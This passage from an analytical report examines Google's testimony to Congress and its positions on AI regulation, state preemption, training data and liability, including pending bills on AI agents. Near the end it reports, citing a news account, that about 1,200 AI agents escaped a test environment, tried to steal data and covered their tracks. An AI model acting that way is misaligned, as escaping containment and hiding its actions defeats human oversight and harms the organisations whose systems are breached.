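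Hansen (2025), in *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, said that government-backed hackers had until recently used AI mostly for routine work such as research and troubleshooting. Over the previous year, however, Google had found malware that called on language models while it was running, to write malicious scripts or disguise its own code. Hansen considered this still at an early stage. His account was more worrying than Walker's fifteen months earlier, though Walker had talked mainly about propaganda.

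Hansen argued that AI could end up helping defenders, who have to protect everything at once, more than attackers, who need only one success. Google's Big Sleep system searches for unknown flaws in software, and it had found one that attackers already knew about and planned to use. Google reported the flaw for repair before they could. Another system, CodeMender, fixes flaws automatically. Hansen predicted that CodeMender would be the most significant security advance in many years but gave no figures on how often its repairs worked. He called for industry security standards but did not ask for a law, and said little about how Google would catch customers using its cloud to run attacks.

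Joyce appeared less than six months later, on 4 June 2026 (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). By then Google had found the first evidence that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The criminals had built their own software around an existing model and had no access to the powerful new models that Congress was worried about, so restricting the newest models would not be enough to stop such attacks.

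She asked for cybersecurity grants to help operators of water, electricity and other essential services. She also wanted companies and government to go beyond sharing intelligence and do more to disrupt attackers. In January, Google had taken down a network that more than 500 threat actors used to hide their locations.

Two days before the hearing, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to advanced models. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, thought this left the country "crossing our fingers". Anthropic had chosen to warn the government and let defenders prepare before releasing Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, but another developer might not. He asked all four witnesses whether vetting should become mandatory for companies like Google.

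Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, preferred the voluntary approach. Joyce did not answer, though Magaziner had put the question to the whole panel and did not press her individually. She had already praised the administration for the order, and she told the subcommittee more than once that AI was too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well. Pichai had used almost the same words in March 2023. Answering Magaziner's question would have given her a chance to say what regulating well would involve.

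### What the questions added

The prepared statements from these hearings reveal little more than those Doshi and Vorhaus gave the forums. Erickson, like Doshi, listed flood forecasts and wildfire tracking among the benefits. Walker repeated Vorhaus's count of the attacker groups that Google tracks. The hearings were more informative mainly because members could ask follow-up questions in public. Carlos's prepared testimony did not mention that Google trained its AI on YouTube data, and she confirmed it only when Hawley asked.

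Carlos was well placed to discuss music and the NO FAKES Act but not pornography or advertising revenue, so she had to offer Hawley written follow-ups on those subjects.

The hearing was about government pressure on platforms, so Blackburn's question about Gemma was a detour of the kind Schumer had designed the forums to avoid. But in answering it, a Google vice president discussed a failure in one of the company's released models, which neither Doshi nor Vorhaus had done in their statements to the forums.

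## What has Google asked for on federal AI law and liability?

Google has asked the federal government to regulate AI through existing sector rules, override state laws on the most advanced models and protect access to training data. It wants liability to fall on whoever controls the step that went wrong, often the customer using a model rather than the company that built it. Google set out most of these positions in a submission to the White House in March 2025. It has since endorsed two dozen bills on jobs and training. It has no known public position on the Senate's 2026 proposals for a duty of care or for liability when AI agents hack computers.

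### Existing rules before new ones

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google complained that AI policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and had often ignored the harm misguided regulation could do to innovation, competitiveness and scientific leadership.

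Sixteen months earlier, Doshi and Vorhaus had used much of their forum statements to describe how Google guarded against those risks. The company now had a more sympathetic audience, since Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI soon after returning to office. The complaint also included few examples from American law. Google criticised a Biden-era export rule that it thought disproportionately burdened US cloud companies, but Congress had imposed hardly any rules on AI itself.

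Google wanted regulation to focus on particular uses of AI, build on existing rules for each sector and intervene directly "only where demonstrably necessary". It pointed out that an autocorrect feature does not pose the same risks as a medical system in an emergency room. It also thought technical standards would often work better than definitions or thresholds written into law, because standards are easier to update.

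Google did not ask for a new AI regulator. In a passage mainly about foreign rules, it said governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying models. A licence is such a checkpoint, so this position is hard to reconcile with the licences and independent oversight body that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023, and that Microsoft's Brad Smith supported.

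The case for regulating AI by sector is strong where the danger depends on how AI is used. A health regulator already knows how to judge a medical product, whereas a new AI agency would have to learn. The case is weaker where the danger comes from the model itself. A model that is very good at breaking into computers can threaten banks, hospitals and water companies at once, and no single sector's regulator would be responsible for it.

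Google partly accepted this. It wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to lead evaluations of the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it wanted those evaluations to be voluntary. It also proposed that each developer work with its home government on testing and that other countries accept the results, which would spare American companies repeated tests abroad. But foreign governments would have less reason to trust a testing system that companies could decline to join.

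Google supported some mandates. It urged policymakers to require open data standards across the government's cloud services and suggested they consider action against anticompetitive software licensing and bundling. Those measures would have made it easier for Google to win government business from established suppliers.

### One national law

Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws that affect "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. It wanted a single national framework focused on national security, but did not specify any binding duties the framework would place on developers.

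Pichai made a similar case on Fox News Sunday in late 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Urges US Congress to Pass a National AI*, he said more than 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures and asked how companies could cope with such varied rules and still compete with China. He wanted a national law that protected people without halting progress. The article has no detail on what that law should require of Google.

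The number of bills exaggerates the problem, because many state bills never pass. Pichai's underlying point is stronger, because a company may train a model once and offer it in every state, so one strict state can in effect set the rules for the whole country. But if Congress overrode state laws without passing binding rules of its own, the most powerful models would be subject to fewer laws than before.

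Preemption might also affect people who sue after being harmed, because such claims usually rest on state law. Google did not say whether the "state-level laws that affect frontier AI models" included ordinary negligence and product liability law. If they did, preemption could affect Google's liability more than anything the company said about liability directly.

The bipartisan House framework proposed in June 2026 would give Google part of what it wanted, but only for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes it as barring states from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models. Large developers would in turn have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Google has no known public position on the draft.

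Google's general policy has changed little. The company still supports a "pro-innovation policy agenda" and industry-driven technical standards in *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*, on its policy site.

### Training data and disclosure

Google also wanted to keep training its models on publicly available copyrighted material. In the March 2025 submission, it relied on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission, and on exceptions for text and data mining. It argued that training under these rules did not significantly affect copyright holders, and that the rules spared developers long and unpredictable negotiations.

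Google's best example came from science, where AI tools can search the published literature for new hypotheses. But it offered no evidence that training does little harm to copyright holders. Musicians and publishers might also get paid through the negotiations Google wanted to avoid. The administration could support Google's reading of fair use, but courts decide what fair use covers.

Google asked for similar leeway under privacy law, with exemptions for publicly available information. It still supported a national approach to privacy, as the senators' roadmap had.

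Google favoured disclosure through technical reports and model cards, which are short documents describing a model's purpose, performance and limits. Both were already common in the industry. Google asked the government to oppose compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, help competitors copy products or show attackers how to get around a model's protections.

The last of these worries is reasonable, since a detailed account of a safety filter could help someone defeat it. But it is mainly an argument against publishing the details, which a company could still give to a regulator in confidence.

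Google was similarly cautious about labels for AI-generated content. It wanted the government to support wider use of watermarks and other voluntary standards, including its own SynthID, but acknowledged that a determined person could remove such markers.

### Two dozen bills on jobs

In 2026 Google began endorsing specific bills on work and training. Wall lists 24, including eight added on 11 June, in three groups.

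- Six would help policymakers measure AI's effects on the economy. They include the AI Workforce PREPARE Act and a bill for an Economy of the Future Commission, led by Mark Warner and the forum host Mike Rounds.
- Eleven concern education and skills, from apprenticeships and student grants to AI courses.
- Seven would encourage businesses and government to adopt AI or train people to use it.

One of the education bills, the AI Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act, closely matches a proposal in the Senate roadmap. Todd Young, another of the forum hosts, is one of the bill's sponsors. Google presents the whole list as bipartisan, although a few of the bills have only one named sponsor or sponsors from only one party.

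These endorsements are much more specific than anything Pichai is known to have told the first forum about workers. They would also burden Google little, since, judging by Wall's descriptions, none of the 24 would restrict how a company builds a model or decide who is liable when one causes harm. Google has named bills and their sponsors when it wanted something passed, but the closest it has come to doing so on liability is YouTube's support for the NO FAKES Act, which covers only digital replicas.

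### How Google would divide liability

The Senate roadmap left liability almost completely open. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group only asked committees to consider whether holding developers, deployers and users accountable required "additional standards, or clarity around existing standards". The senators noted that AI products act with varying degrees of autonomy, which makes legal responsibility hard to assign.

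Google gave its own answer ten months later. It argued that if a government imposes legal obligations on high-risk AI, whoever has the most control over a step should bear the responsibility for that step and any liability that comes with it. The developer often cannot see how a deployer uses its model and may never deal with the people who use the final product. Google therefore thought deployers were often best placed to understand the risks of a particular use, manage them and monitor the results.

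It added that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers or end users, but should instead give deployers the information they need to comply with the law, such as how a model was trained or how people can oversee it.

Suppose a clinic adapts a general language model to summarise patients' medical histories. One summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, and a doctor who relies on it prescribes penicillin, which seriously harms the patient. Under Google's principle, liability depends on what went wrong.

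| What went wrong | Who had most control over that step |
|---|---|
| The clinic connected the model to out-of-date records | The clinic, as deployer |
| The clinic's changes taught the model to shorten histories too much | The clinic, as deployer |
| The doctor ignored an instruction to check the full record for allergies | The doctor, as user |
| The original model tended to drop details from long documents, and its developer had not warned the clinic | The developer |

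There is a good argument for starting with the clinic, because it knows who its patients are and what could happen to them if a summary left out an allergy. It can try the system on old cases, make doctors check every summary and keep a record of mistakes. The developer may not know the clinic exists. If developers had to pay for every careless use of their models, they might stop selling to clinics or make careful clinics pay for the mistakes of others.

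The reply is that only the developer can properly test or repair the model. The clinic may discover that summaries sometimes omit allergies, but without access to the original training it probably can't find the cause. If a hundred clinics run into the same flaw, each can only work around it, while the developer could fix it for all of them. A developer that never has to pay for such flaws has less reason to look for them.

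That reply is slightly too strong, because the clinic can test the model on its own patients' records and may be able to correct some errors by training it further. But the reply exposes the main weakness in Google's principle, which works best when everyone knows which step failed. Two failures may combine. For example, the model's tendency to drop details might be harmless until a clinic uses it on long medical histories and lets doctors skip the check. Google did not say how to divide liability in such a case, or who should have to prove the cause.

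The burden of proof matters most to the patient, who knows least about how the system works. The developer's documentation would help the clinic but might not reach the patient. A lawsuit could force the companies to hand over more, but the patient would first have to find a lawyer willing to bring an expensive case.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, has urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, so a developer might have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. Ohm also thought that existing state law on civil wrongs could partly address the problem, which is another reason the scope of preemption matters.

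Two bills would make it easier to sue over AI. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims over them (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). In October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in the House, proposed the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Google has no known public position on either bill.

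Google's principle would not always protect Google, because the company often both builds a model and offers it to the public. In the Gemma dispute, for instance, Google had developed the model and ran the website where people could ask it questions.

### The Senate's duty-of-care talks

By September 2026, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar over a law that would put responsibility directly on developers. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, first reported the talks for Reuters on 11 September.

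The proposal would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). Reuters could not immediately determine what would count as "reasonable". The government might also be able to block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

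The bill would cover only the most capable models. Reuters identified Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the three American companies that have them, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In her second report, Rozen named only Anthropic and OpenAI as known for the most advanced models. No bill text was public at that point, so it was unclear exactly which models the bill would cover, but a law aimed at the leading developers would probably include Google.

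Google has no known public position on these talks. Its March 2025 submission suggests it would welcome the limits on state laws and object to giving the government power to block a model. It would also have reason to resist compulsory audits, since it had asked for voluntary evaluations. This is a guess, because AI became much more capable in the following eighteen months and Google's view may have changed. Google may also prefer a federal law it dislikes to dozens of state laws.

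Other companies were more outspoken. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for greater government oversight, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Pichai was not among the executives it named, though it gave them only as examples. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks and supported federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Google may have been just as active in private.

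Companies had little need to publicly oppose the proposal, because Trump was already doing so. He said on 14 September that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules. Two weeks later the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

### Who answers for an AI agent?

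Hawley had a narrower proposal on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on their own. Companies had disclosed several cases in which their most advanced models broke into other organisations' computers. In one, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued that an agent is a product and that its maker should be responsible if reckless design leads it to shut down a bank or a hospital emergency room. By the next day, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

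The bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to 葉, an operator would be liable for knowingly and recklessly letting an agent cause damage, while a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

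The developer's test appears stricter than the "reckless design" standard that Hawley had announced days earlier, because a company can fail to take reasonable care without being reckless. Google would also struggle to argue that it did not know what such systems can do, because Hansen and Joyce had already told Congress about AI-assisted hacking and Google's Big Sleep system looks for flaws in software. Any case against the company would probably depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

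Google has no known public position on this bill either. Its 2025 principle would support holding developers responsible for the safeguards they build into a model, because they have the most control over them. But Google also said that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers, and Hawley and Murphy's bill would sometimes hold a developer liable even when a customer had set the agent to work. The principle is easier to apply when a company's own agents escape during testing, because the developer is then also the operator.

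Google offers a blueprint for governing agents, the TRUST framework, on its policy site. Google says the framework considers how agents interact with users and the wider digital world, which is not a position on Hawley's bill.

The company has been clearer about open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. 葉 reported that Google was one of more than 70 companies that urged policymakers not to ban these models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought they were more likely to do the opposite. Rules based on control are hard to apply to open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards after downloading them. Google's principle would then pass most of the responsibility to the user, but under Hawley and Murphy's bill, a court might first have to decide whether safeguards that anyone can remove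 were reasonable.
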